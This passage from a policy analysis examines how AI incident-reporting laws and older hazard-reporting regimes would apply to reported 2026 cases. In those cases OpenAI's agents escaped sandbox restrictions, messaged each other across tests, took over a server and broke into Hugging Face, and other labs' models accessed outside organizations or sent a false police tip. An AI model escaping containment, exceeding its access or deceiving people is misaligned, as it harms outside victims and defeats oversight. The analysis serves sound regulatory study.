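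Herbosch takes the broader view that the incident was reportable. The Act's wording leaves room for this view because it includes harm that an incident causes "indirectly" and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. An intrusion into a company's live systems could be serious harm to property, if property includes computer systems and data. The Commission's nonbinding guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, which weakens the objection about testing, although the unreleased model did most of the damage.

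The narrow reading seems closer to the text, but the broad one seems closer to what the Commission expects. OpenAI's decision to notify does not show which reading the company accepts. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the Commission's rules. A company that is unsure whether it must report therefore has little to lose by doing so.

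### The other incidents

OpenAI was more selective about later cases. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry to perform harmless tasks and retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

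OpenAI also did not report another incident in May, in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised forum. Reuters made it public. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since it reported only the Hugging Face incident, the worst of those known.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta announced breakouts by their own models. A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In October, Anthropic disclosed the 20 visa applications and a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police.

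The table separates the time each developer took to detect an incident from the time it then took to tell someone.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | When it told someone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13, with early signs from late May | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | No formal EU report by September 18 |
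| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | Unclear | Unclear | The government, a month after detection |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | During an outside laboratory's test; date unclear | Unclear | The public, after nearly two months |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | The US government, then the public in October |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | The police in early October |

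Hoefer reports that in the Philadelphia case, the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that delay was in detection, and Anthropic then told the police within a couple of weeks at most. In the Medicare case, the delay was in reporting, because OpenAI wanted to finish its internal investigation of the breach before telling the Australian government. It has since apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google told the public about the Gemini case only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

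If the reporting deadline ran from when a company learned of an incident, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia sooner. That rule would not have helped the Philadelphia police unless the law also treated Anthropic as knowing what a careful developer would have found in its logs.

### Responses from regulators and from OpenAI

In early September, the Commission warned AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews's reporting.

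The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents that the two companies had already provided inadequate. The power to demand more information therefore mattered at least as much as the first notice. That power may still have limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

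If California required developers to report these incidents as well as monitor for them, the word "could" would bring the law closer to a duty to report hazards. But the definition would leave out the visa applications and the police tip, because neither involved bypassing security controls to reach confidential information. The emphasis on training is also slightly misplaced. SB 53 already requires incident reports to state whether internal use of a model was involved, and it did not cover the Hugging Face incident mainly because nobody was hurt.

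OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for the request. Darren Kimura, an AI executive, said smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the cost of stricter rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That doesn't make the rules wrong, but it is a reason to look carefully at who they would cover.

In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment, in which models took actions nobody intended. It also announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. It had already changed its response to the most severe alerts, so that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had followed that rule on June 27, and had classed the alert as one of the most severe, they would probably have stopped the test two weeks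 before the break-in. OpenAI sets these rules itself and can change them.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint opens by alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of answering the state's investigative subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is the closest the introduction comes to a reporting claim, but it alleges obstruction of an investigation rather than failure to report an incident. The caption does not rule out an argument based on a reporting duty, because a claim under the unfair competition law can rest on a breach of another statute. But that argument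 would have been difficult for the attorney general to make, because the state's own emergency office was on record as saying that no report was due.

### The Hugging Face facts under the older laws

The hazard-reporting laws that cover heater manufacturers, chemical companies and device makers do not apply to AI models. Read literally, none of them would have required OpenAI to report what it knew, because the research model was not on sale and nobody was physically injured.

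The comparison works only if harm to other people's computers is treated as injury to people, and the models together with the sandboxes they ran in are treated as the product. Under those assumptions, the table shows the last day on which each report could have arrived, depending on which discovery started the reporting period.

| What OpenAI staff had found | Section 15(b) | Section 8(e) | Device-malfunction rule |
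| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May: forbidden internet access and agents exchanging messages | June 17 | June 25 | June 25 |
| June 27: suspicious network activity that came from a hacking test | July 21 | July 27 | July 27 |
| July 5: administrator access to an internal server | July 27 | August 4 | August 4 |
| July 20: evidence of involvement in the Hugging Face attack | July 21 | August 19 | August 19 |

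I counted the late-May discovery from May 26, so the dates in the first row are approximate. The Section 15(b) dates in the first three rows use the full 16 working days that the CPSC's rules normally allow. The last row allows only 24 hours because there was little left to investigate by July 20. Each row matters only if the earlier discoveries did not require a report.

#### Section 15(b)

Section 15(b) would probably have required a report by June 17, more than three weeks before the break-in. When agents reach the internet against their operator's restrictions, that is good evidence of a defect, and the CPSC tells companies to report when in doubt.

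OpenAI could reply that the late-May evidence showed agents breaking rules to finish their tasks, with no sign that they would attack anyone. Its later investigation found that some agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, but it is unclear whether the team that noticed the internet access knew this. Evidence this weak might have justified only an investigation.

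The argument for a report is much stronger from July 5, because staff had found a serious compromise of an internal server and the leaders responsible for handling incidents were already involved. If the company needed no further time to decide, it had only 24 hours to report. July 5 was a Sunday, so the report would have been due by July 7 at the latest, four days before agents entered Hugging Face.

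OpenAI spent July 5 and 6 blocking the routes its agents had used and then restarted the tests. Those fixes, like Shimano's design changes, would have counted as evidence that OpenAI had noticed a hazard.

The analogy is weakest in treating a research model as a "product". The CPSC's rule protects people from goods that companies have sold. A research model in a laboratory is more like a prototype, and a heater manufacturer normally has no duty to report that a prototype caught fire on a test bench. Unlike that fire, however, OpenAI's agents could reach people outside the laboratory.

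#### Section 8(e)

Section 8(e) suits an unreleased model better because it has no exemption for research and development. A notice would have been due by June 25 if the team that noticed the problem in late May understood what it meant. OpenAI could not have argued that the value of the tests outweighed the risk.

A company hoping to avoid a report could easily have argued that the agents' behavior only corroborated a known danger. METR had already reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, and in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system, though a researcher had challenged it to. But agents in separate tests leaving messages for one another looks like a new kind of behavior, which EPA's exemption would not cover.

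The duty on individual employees might have made the biggest difference. The people who saw the forbidden internet access in May would have had to pass the information on, and the company would have had to tell them in writing if it decided not to report it. According to OpenAI, the significance of that access was still not apparent to the relevant leaders in July.

#### The device-malfunction rule

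The FDA's rule gives the clearest starting date, because what the team saw in late May would count even if its managers never heard about it. The malfunction is also fairly clear, because the sandbox was supposed to control the agents' internet access and failed to do so.

It is uncertain whether the same failure would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. In May, the company did not yet have the evidence from July, when the failure recurred and harmed Hugging Face. If a recurrence seemed likely to do serious damage, the report was due by June 25. If not, the discovery on July 5 is a stronger case for requiring a report, since the agents had by then taken over a server.

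That discovery might also have triggered the FDA's deadline of five working days for urgent risks. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5. If it did so to protect outsiders, the report would have been due on July 10, the day before the break-in. If it was only repairing its own equipment, the ordinary 30-day deadline would have applied.

Each of the older rules could have led to a report before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the agency and the company agreed that the signs in May or early July were serious enough to report. If nothing before July 20 counted, even the CPSC's 24-hour limit would not have required a report until July 21, when OpenAI told the public anyway.

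#### The other incidents under the same clocks

OpenAI said nothing for a month after it discovered the Medicare breach. That delay would have been close to the limit under Section 8(e) or the device rule, and probably too long under Section 15(b). If Google knew about the Gemini attacks for the nearly two months before it told the public, it would have missed all three deadlines, unless it had told the agency privately.

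Anthropic's report of the false police tip would have been on time under the two 30-day rules, even though the police heard about it more than two months after the model sent it. The CPSC and EPA presume that a company knows what a careful company would have found, but they developed that standard for complaints and studies that a person could read. A law covering thousands of automated test runs would have to specify how closely a developer must monitor them. OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have helped in July, but it was not using them on the hacking tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

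## Whether penalties or protection from penalties brings earlier reports

After OpenAI detected its agents' breach of the Medicare portal, it waited a month to tell the Australian government. A reporting law could try to shorten such delays by fining companies for late reports, which would make silence more expensive, or by promising not to punish companies that come forward, which would make it safer for them to be candid.

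The two approaches conflict most when a company is already late in reporting a hazard. The threat of a heavy fine, which gave it a reason to report on time, now encourages it to keep quiet.

### When a fine outweighs the savings from delay

A company that cares only about money will report on time if

*p* × *F* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that a regulator catches and fines the company if it delays reporting, *F* is the size of the fine, and *S* is what the company saves by delaying. An AI developer might save money by launching a model on schedule instead of pausing to fix it.

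Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $30 billion. Reporting a hazard would postpone a launch and cost the developer $20 million in profit, which is about six hours of revenue. The developer thinks a regulator has a 10% chance of catching it if it doesn't report. The table applies these three hypothetical figures to three maximum fines, including the consumer-product cap, which does not cover AI models.

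| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent in revenue | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Chance of detection needed to deter delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 18 minutes | $100,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Consumer products, related series | $17.15 million | 5 hours | $1.7 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $900 million | 11 days | $90 million | More than 2.2% |

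Only the EU fine would make this developer report on time. SB 53's maximum fine applies to each violation, but at a 10% chance of detection, the developer would need to face fines for more than 200 violations before it had a financial reason to report on time.

The EU figure may be too high, because regulators rarely collect the maximum. DuPont's penalty in the PFOA case was less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the first count alone. If the EU fined this developer 6% of its maximum, the fine would be $54 million and the expected fine only $5.4 million, so the developer would again gain financially by delaying.

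Once a company expects to pay a fixed maximum fine, waiting another month to report doesn't increase what it owes. A daily fine like EPA's keeps growing, so even a company that is already late has some reason to report today.

### What the formula leaves out

Criminal liability changes managers' incentives because the money a company saves by reporting late doesn't make up for a manager's own prison sentence. The 2023 convictions of two executives over the Gree dehumidifiers probably worried other managers more than a corporate fine would have. But prosecutions are so rare that their effect is hard to measure.

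The threat of lawsuits can encourage a company to report an incident early or to hide it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defense. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company may want to disclose an incident early if it expects outsiders to discover it, since concealment would make a lawsuit worse, but it has a reason to stay quiet if it thinks it can keep the incident secret. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

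Concern for reputation can also either encourage or discourage early reports. Prompt disclosure can make a developer look responsible, but if its competitors stay silent, it can make that developer look like the only one with a problem.

The formula also applies only if somebody does the calculation. At Elementis, one official decided, without checking the law, not to report the cancer study. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip. In cases like these, a fine can bring earlier reports only if the threat of it leads the company to monitor its models and train its staff beforehand.

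### Aviation's protected reports

Supporters of protected reporting have their best example in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, but nobody is hurt. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, a short commentary, describes what the system offers her:

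1. She sends her report to NASA instead of the FAA.
2. NASA removes the information that identifies her before anyone else sees the report, and returns it to her with proof that she filed.
3. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it waives her fine, provided that the violation was inadvertent and she reported it within ten days.

According to Wei and Heim, the FAA also cannot use the report itself to take action against her, with certain exceptions. This protection matters because, without it, a report could give the agency evidence for a case it could not otherwise have brought.

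The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. A pilot who knowingly ignored a safety rule could not escape punishment by filing a report.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or over 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim say it has collected safety information unavailable from any other source. They credit the protections, NASA's independence from the regulator, and the FAA's decision to involve pilots and others in the industry early in the design.

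Critics of voluntary systems reply that volunteers choose what to report. A large number of reports doesn't show how many events went unreported, or whether those include the worst ones. If reports double, pilots might be making twice as many mistakes, or they might trust the system more. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

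The rail industry's experience also suggests that protection from penalties isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration created a similar program for reporting close calls and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Companies seem to want evidence that reporting improves safety, as well as a promise that it won't hurt them.

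AI could resemble rail more than aviation. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data. They add that the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs. They also worry that a close partnership between developers and a regulator could make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies.

Immunity is worth no more than the punishment it removes. A pilot who fears for her career may value it highly, but immunity from a $1 million fine is worth almost nothing to a developer with $30 billion in revenue. A safe harbor attached to SB 53's penalties would therefore give such a developer very little reason to report.

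The aviation model may suit AI engineers better than their employers. Engineers seldom face fines, but they may fear dismissal, especially since OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers in October 2026. If the recipient removed names before passing on a report, engineers would have some protection, although a report from a team of four might still identify its author.

### Evidence from companies that came forward

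EPA's chemical audit program is a useful case because the same companies faced two penalty schemes. The threat of heavy daily fines had not led them to report their old studies, but they reported a good number when EPA offered fixed, capped penalties.

Supporters of protection can argue that the discount worked where the threat had failed, though the discount was attractive only because the full penalty was so large. DuPont joined the program and still withheld its placenta study, so a company may use a safe harbor to disclose some of its secrets while withholding the most damaging one. The program also had no comparison group, so no one can say how many studies the companies would have reported without it.

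EPA later created a permanent Audit Policy covering many environmental laws. A company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. EPA can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat offenders and violations that caused serious harm.

In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations under this policy if they had recently been the target of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The result supports both sides of the dispute, but it is correlational. Regulators tend to target facilities they suspect, and those facilities may have had more violations to disclose.

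In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Companies may have been hiding the serious ones, or their audits may have been better at finding paperwork errors. Either way, a regulator that relied on these disclosures would have underestimated how serious the industry's violations were.

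The FDA's figures on medical devices show the limits of a duty with weak enforcement. Many manufacturers report late, but in Everhart and colleagues' data, late reports were about half as common for deaths as for malfunctions. The formula would predict this pattern, because hospitals must also tell the FDA about deaths but have no duty to report malfunctions. A manufacturer that delays reporting a death is therefore more likely to be caught.

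Other possible explanations are that staff deal with a death first because it is more serious, or that malfunctions take longer to confirm. The study did not compare manufacturers that faced different penalties, so it does not show how much a higher fine would help. The riskiest devices also had a higher rate of late reports, which fits the theory badly.

Comparisons of compulsory and voluntary systems usually favor compulsion, but few isolate its effect. New York's hospital figures, for example, come from two systems that covered different events. The best evidence is a study cited by Wei and Heim, which linked compulsory data-breach reporting to fewer complaints of identity theft. It compared states with different laws, which is stronger evidence than a simple correlation. But it measured identity theft, not how quickly companies reported, and Wei and Heim say only that the duty possibly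 deterred unsafe practices.

On balance, the evidence supports using both penalties and protection from them. Companies seem to disclose more when they fear a regulator and when disclosure does them less harm, and offers of leniency alone tend to bring in reports of smaller problems. No study here randomly assigned companies to penalties or protection, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

### What AI companies share voluntarily

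AI companies already have an arrangement for telling one another about dangers. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share certain safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

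- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models
- worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or strengthen a safeguard. The Forum also created legal protections for trade secrets and against antitrust claims, since competitors that exchange information can be accused of colluding.

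The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it does not describe any of them or say how many times companies shared information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used.

By the summer of 2026, the agreement had been in force for more than a year, yet Matias and Zhang report that other companies' incidents came to light only after the Hugging Face break-in. Members may have shared some warning signs in private, but any such sharing evidently did not lead every company to search its own logs.

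The Forum argues that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would produce too many reports and might discourage companies from sharing early signs. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to the government. A fairly simple answer to the second concern is for the law to count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of a hazard, whether or not it tells the Forum. A company could not then avoid the duty by staying out of the Forum.

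A second industry plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), has firmer rules. An alliance of more than 120 organizations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed it in August 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that SAFE would collect incidents and near misses in confidence and aim for shared learning instead of blame. Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, leaks confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the agent lacks permission.

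The draft sets out a series of deadlines, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI智能体失控引担忧 英伟达等120家组织提议建立事故追踪机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report:

- **As soon as possible:** warn the affected organizations.
- **Within 4 working days:** send SAFE a first, confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary account, where appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** report on progress in fixing the problem.

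A developer could not avoid these deadlines by saying its agent had thought it was in a simulation. If OpenAI had been a member and followed the rules, it would have warned Australia weeks sooner.

SAFE has no formal safe harbor, so it does little to ease the fear that a report will be used as evidence against the company that filed it. It relies on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about attackers. That habit may not transfer easily, because a company that shares such information is usually the victim, whereas a developer reporting its own agent is admitting that it may have caused the harm. An Nvidia executive says the plan has met almost no resistance, but, as the railroads showed, enthusiasm before the rules are binding is weak evidence of how companies will act afterward.

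In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes a promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers requires the companies to report incidents to the government.

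The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump said the companies understood that "they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the accord, its steps might one day become law.

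An auditor could raise *p* in the formula by finding an incident that the company had kept quiet. But under the accord the auditor answers to the company's board, so the chance of a fine does not change unless someone has to report the finding to an agency.

OpenAI's disclosures show both the value and the weakness of voluntary reporting. The company revealed six more incidents in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*), though no clear legal duty required it to. The public cannot compare those six with the more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint, because OpenAI chose which cases to describe and the two counts may use different definitions.

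### Combining a duty with a safe harbor

A safe harbor can't replace a penalty, for a reason that a small change to the formula makes clear. Take a company that has missed its deadline and is deciding whether to confess. It will come forward if

*D* + *S* < *p* × *F*

where *D* is the reduced fine it pays for confessing and *S* is now what it would save by continuing to stay silent.

Under the earlier assumptions of a 10% chance of detection, savings of $20 million and a maximum fine of $900 million, silence carries an expected fine of $90 million. After subtracting the savings, the company will confess only if the reduced fine is below $70 million, a discount of more than 92%. Halving the fine would not be enough, because the company would be giving up a 90% chance of paying nothing in exchange for a certain fine of $450 million.

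Under the consumer-product cap, the company would stay silent even if the agency offered to forgive the whole fine, because silence saves it $20 million and carries an expected fine of $1.7 million. Forgiveness can do little to encourage reporting unless the law raises the expected fine above what the company saves.

If penalty discounts are large, a company could stay silent, keep the savings, and confess only when a journalist started asking questions. EPA's Audit Policy suggests that the agency can prevent this by setting a short deadline that starts when the company discovers the problem, and by taking back whatever the company gained by waiting. The agency should also refuse protection once a victim, employee or journalist has revealed the incident.

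An AI law could treat different kinds of conduct as follows.

| What the developer does | How the law responds |
| --- | --- |
| Reports a hazard or near miss on time | No fine for the failure it reports |
| Searches old logs, finds an unreported incident and reports it promptly | A large discount, but the developer repays any savings from the delay |
| Knows of an incident and reports it only after outsiders reveal it | The full late-reporting penalty, growing each day |
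| Conceals an incident or falsifies its logs | The full penalty, and possible criminal charges |

The second row protects companies that search their old records, as Becton Dickinson did. If a law punished developers for every old incident found in such a search, they would have an incentive never to search.

An agency can protect a developer from fines without protecting it from victims' claims. If an AI agent damages a hospital's network, the developer can receive leniency for reporting promptly and still pay for the damage. Kolt and colleagues would go further and shield companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. That would make reports more candid, but a broad version could leave victims paying for the developer's mistake. A narrower rule could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.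 The FAA can similarly use other evidence to pursue a pilot in cases its immunity excludes.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest a kind of bond, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. The agency would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to win a case to collect it, as it might with a fine. But someone would still have to notice that a developer was withholding reports, and the bond would need to be very large to influence a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

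GovAI recommends combining mandatory reports of near misses with trial safe harbors. This makes sense because near misses are the easiest events to hide, and punishing them is the hardest to justify. Wei and Heim find broad agreement among safety researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for them.

It would be difficult to judge a trial of the safe harbor by counting reports, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a rise could mean better reporting or worse behavior. The agency could learn more by having auditors search a random sample of each developer's logs for reportable events and check how many were reported, and how quickly. It could run the same check on developers outside the trial. The audits would also raise the chance of catching a company that stays silent, so the agency would have to start them before the safe harbor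 to separate their effect on reporting from the safe harbor's.

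## Whether agencies read, act on and publish what they are told

Penalties and safe harbors can get companies to report hazards, but the reports protect nobody if no one checks them. Critics of agency notice have good evidence that this happens. A statute restricts what the CPSC can release. EPA stopped posting hazard reports for three years after one employee retired, and the FDA let some manufacturers send their reports to a database that doctors could not see.

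### Section 6(b) and the Peloton treadmill

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers any information that would let the public readily identify a product's manufacturer, according to a fact sheet from CPSC. Before the agency publishes such information, it must normally:

- take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act
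- send the manufacturer a summary and wait at least 15 days
- notify the manufacturer again if the company disputes the information and the agency still plans to publish it.

The manufacturer can also sue to stop publication, according to the copy of the agency's regulation on CustomsMobile, a reference site. Under the U.S. Code, the agency can shorten the 15 days only by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires a shorter period. The restrictions are tighter for Section 15(b) reports, which normally stay confidential.

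According to a Federal Register notice, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that these rules also cover releases under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist cannot avoid them by filing a request. Congress shortened the waiting period from 30 days to 15 in 2008.

The law firm Mintz (2020) defends the process as a quick way to protect companies from inaccurate or misleading disclosures. *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that big companies use it to delay safety information instead of correcting errors. Both can be right. A company that reports whenever it is in doubt will sometimes report a product that turns out to be safe, and it has a fair interest in fixing mistakes before customers read them. But a company that only wants more time can use the same process.

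Peloton's Tread+ treadmill had a slatted belt that could pull people, pets and objects underneath it. Peloton had received more than 150 reports of such incidents, including the death of a child, by the time it notified the CPSC in March 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Peloton to Pay $19M Fine Over Treadmill Hazard* (2023). On April 17 the agency took the unusual step of issuing its own warning, which urged people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading but agreed to a recall in May, according to Harris Beach's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Penalizes Peloton For Reporting And Safety Failure* (2023).

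The Commission unanimously approved a $19.065 million penalty against Peloton on December 28, 2022, according to *Statement of Chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric on Vote to Approve $19.065M Settlement Agreement* (Hoehn-Saric, 2023). Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) divides the total into $16.025 million for late reporting, the most the law then allowed, and $3.04 million for distributing treadmills after the recall.

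For about six weeks in 2021, the agency had Peloton's report but had not warned owners. It is hard to know how much of that delay Section 6(b) caused, because staff also had to investigate. Peloton caused the longer delay by letting more than 150 reports accumulate before it notified the agency.

An AI incident can end in much less than 15 days. OpenAI's agents took about three days to break into Hugging Face and copy its data. An AI law that borrowed the reporting duty from Section 15(b) would therefore need a different disclosure rule, or at least an exception that let the agency warn likely victims at once.

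### EPA's unposted notices

EPA has much more freedom to publish than the CPSC. According to The Intercept (2021), EPA posted 481 substantial-risk notices in ChemView, its public chemical database, in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From January 2019 to the autumn of 2021, it received at least 1,240 more notices but posted only one. The chemicals in those notices could cause serious harm, including eye corrosion and brain damage. Two EPA employees told The Intercept that companies had kept submitting the studies.

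According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting 'Critically Important' Chemical Risk Data* (2021), EPA said it had stopped posting chemical risk notices because the employee who updated the website had retired and no law required the agency to keep it current. Anyone who wanted to see a new notice immediately had to visit EPA's headquarters in Washington.

EPA's own scientists apparently had trouble using the notices too. PEER, a group that supports public employees who work on the environment, says the agency also stopped adding them to an easily searchable internal database, which made them harder for staff to use when assessing the same chemicals. EPA replied that the notices had always been available inside the agency. Both statements could be true if the notices were kept in paper files that few staff knew how to find.

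In January 2022, PEER sued under the Freedom of Information Act. EPA resumed posting on January 25, and by then the backlog had passed 1,300, according to PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022). EPA (2022) blamed the lapse on limited resources. It now tries to publish each complete notice within a week of receiving it, according to a later EPA update.

The backlog grew by only about 36 notices a month, or fewer than two per working day. One employee had apparently kept up with a similar number before, but EPA had no obligation to replace that person.

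### The FDA's hidden database

The FDA deliberately kept far more reports out of public view. Around 2000, it began exempting some device manufacturers from filing individual reports in MAUDE, its public database. They sent summaries to an internal database instead. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to MedTech Dive. In March 2019, KFF Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016.

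Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a surgical stapler malfunction, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. But the public database, MAUDE, contained only 84 reports of stapler-related harm, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 through the summary program, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. A hospital that checked MAUDE before buying staplers would have concluded that problems were rare, so the partial record was probably worse than none.

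FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb at first had no immediate plans to release the reports, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. A few months later the agency ended the program and published the whole database of 5.7 million incidents over two decades. Nearly half a million reports concerned breast implants. By then an advisory panel had recommended moving staplers to a higher-risk class. The FDA had received almost 4,700 of the stapler reports in 2017 alone, so it had held much of the evidence for at least a year before journalists drew attention to it.

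### Who reads the reports

Device manufacturers sent the FDA about 4.4 million initial reports in the 40 months that Everhart and colleagues studied, or roughly 3,600 a day. No agency could have an expert read each one closely. In 2009, when there were far fewer reports, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that the FDA's device center did not consistently read new reports promptly and rarely acted when companies filed late.

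The number of AI reports would probably be closer to EPA's. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control, if spread over a year, would produce fewer than two reports a week. The total could rise steeply if developers had to report every attempt that a safeguard blocked, since a single test can involve more than a thousand agents, but the agency could ask only for counts of the routine cases. The harder problem is finding people who can tell whether a strange log shows a harmless fault or the start of something dangerous.

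California has assigned SB 53's AI reporting system to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget included two positions and $618,000 a year for the office to set up the system, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The budget also included eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to carry out its part of SB 53. Committee staff noted that the original estimate left out the emergency office's costs because of late amendments to the bill.

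Two people can read a few reports a week, but they could not reconstruct what hundreds of agents did inside a company's network, and SB 53 doesn't require them to. Under the text on Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The section gives it no power to investigate a developer or order a fix. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) similarly criticizes the state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

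Because the office has so few staff, the order in which they read reports matters a great deal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Staff can read reports slowly and look for patterns for that purpose, but they would have to read quickly to stop an attack, so the office would need a quick first check to separate the two kinds of report.

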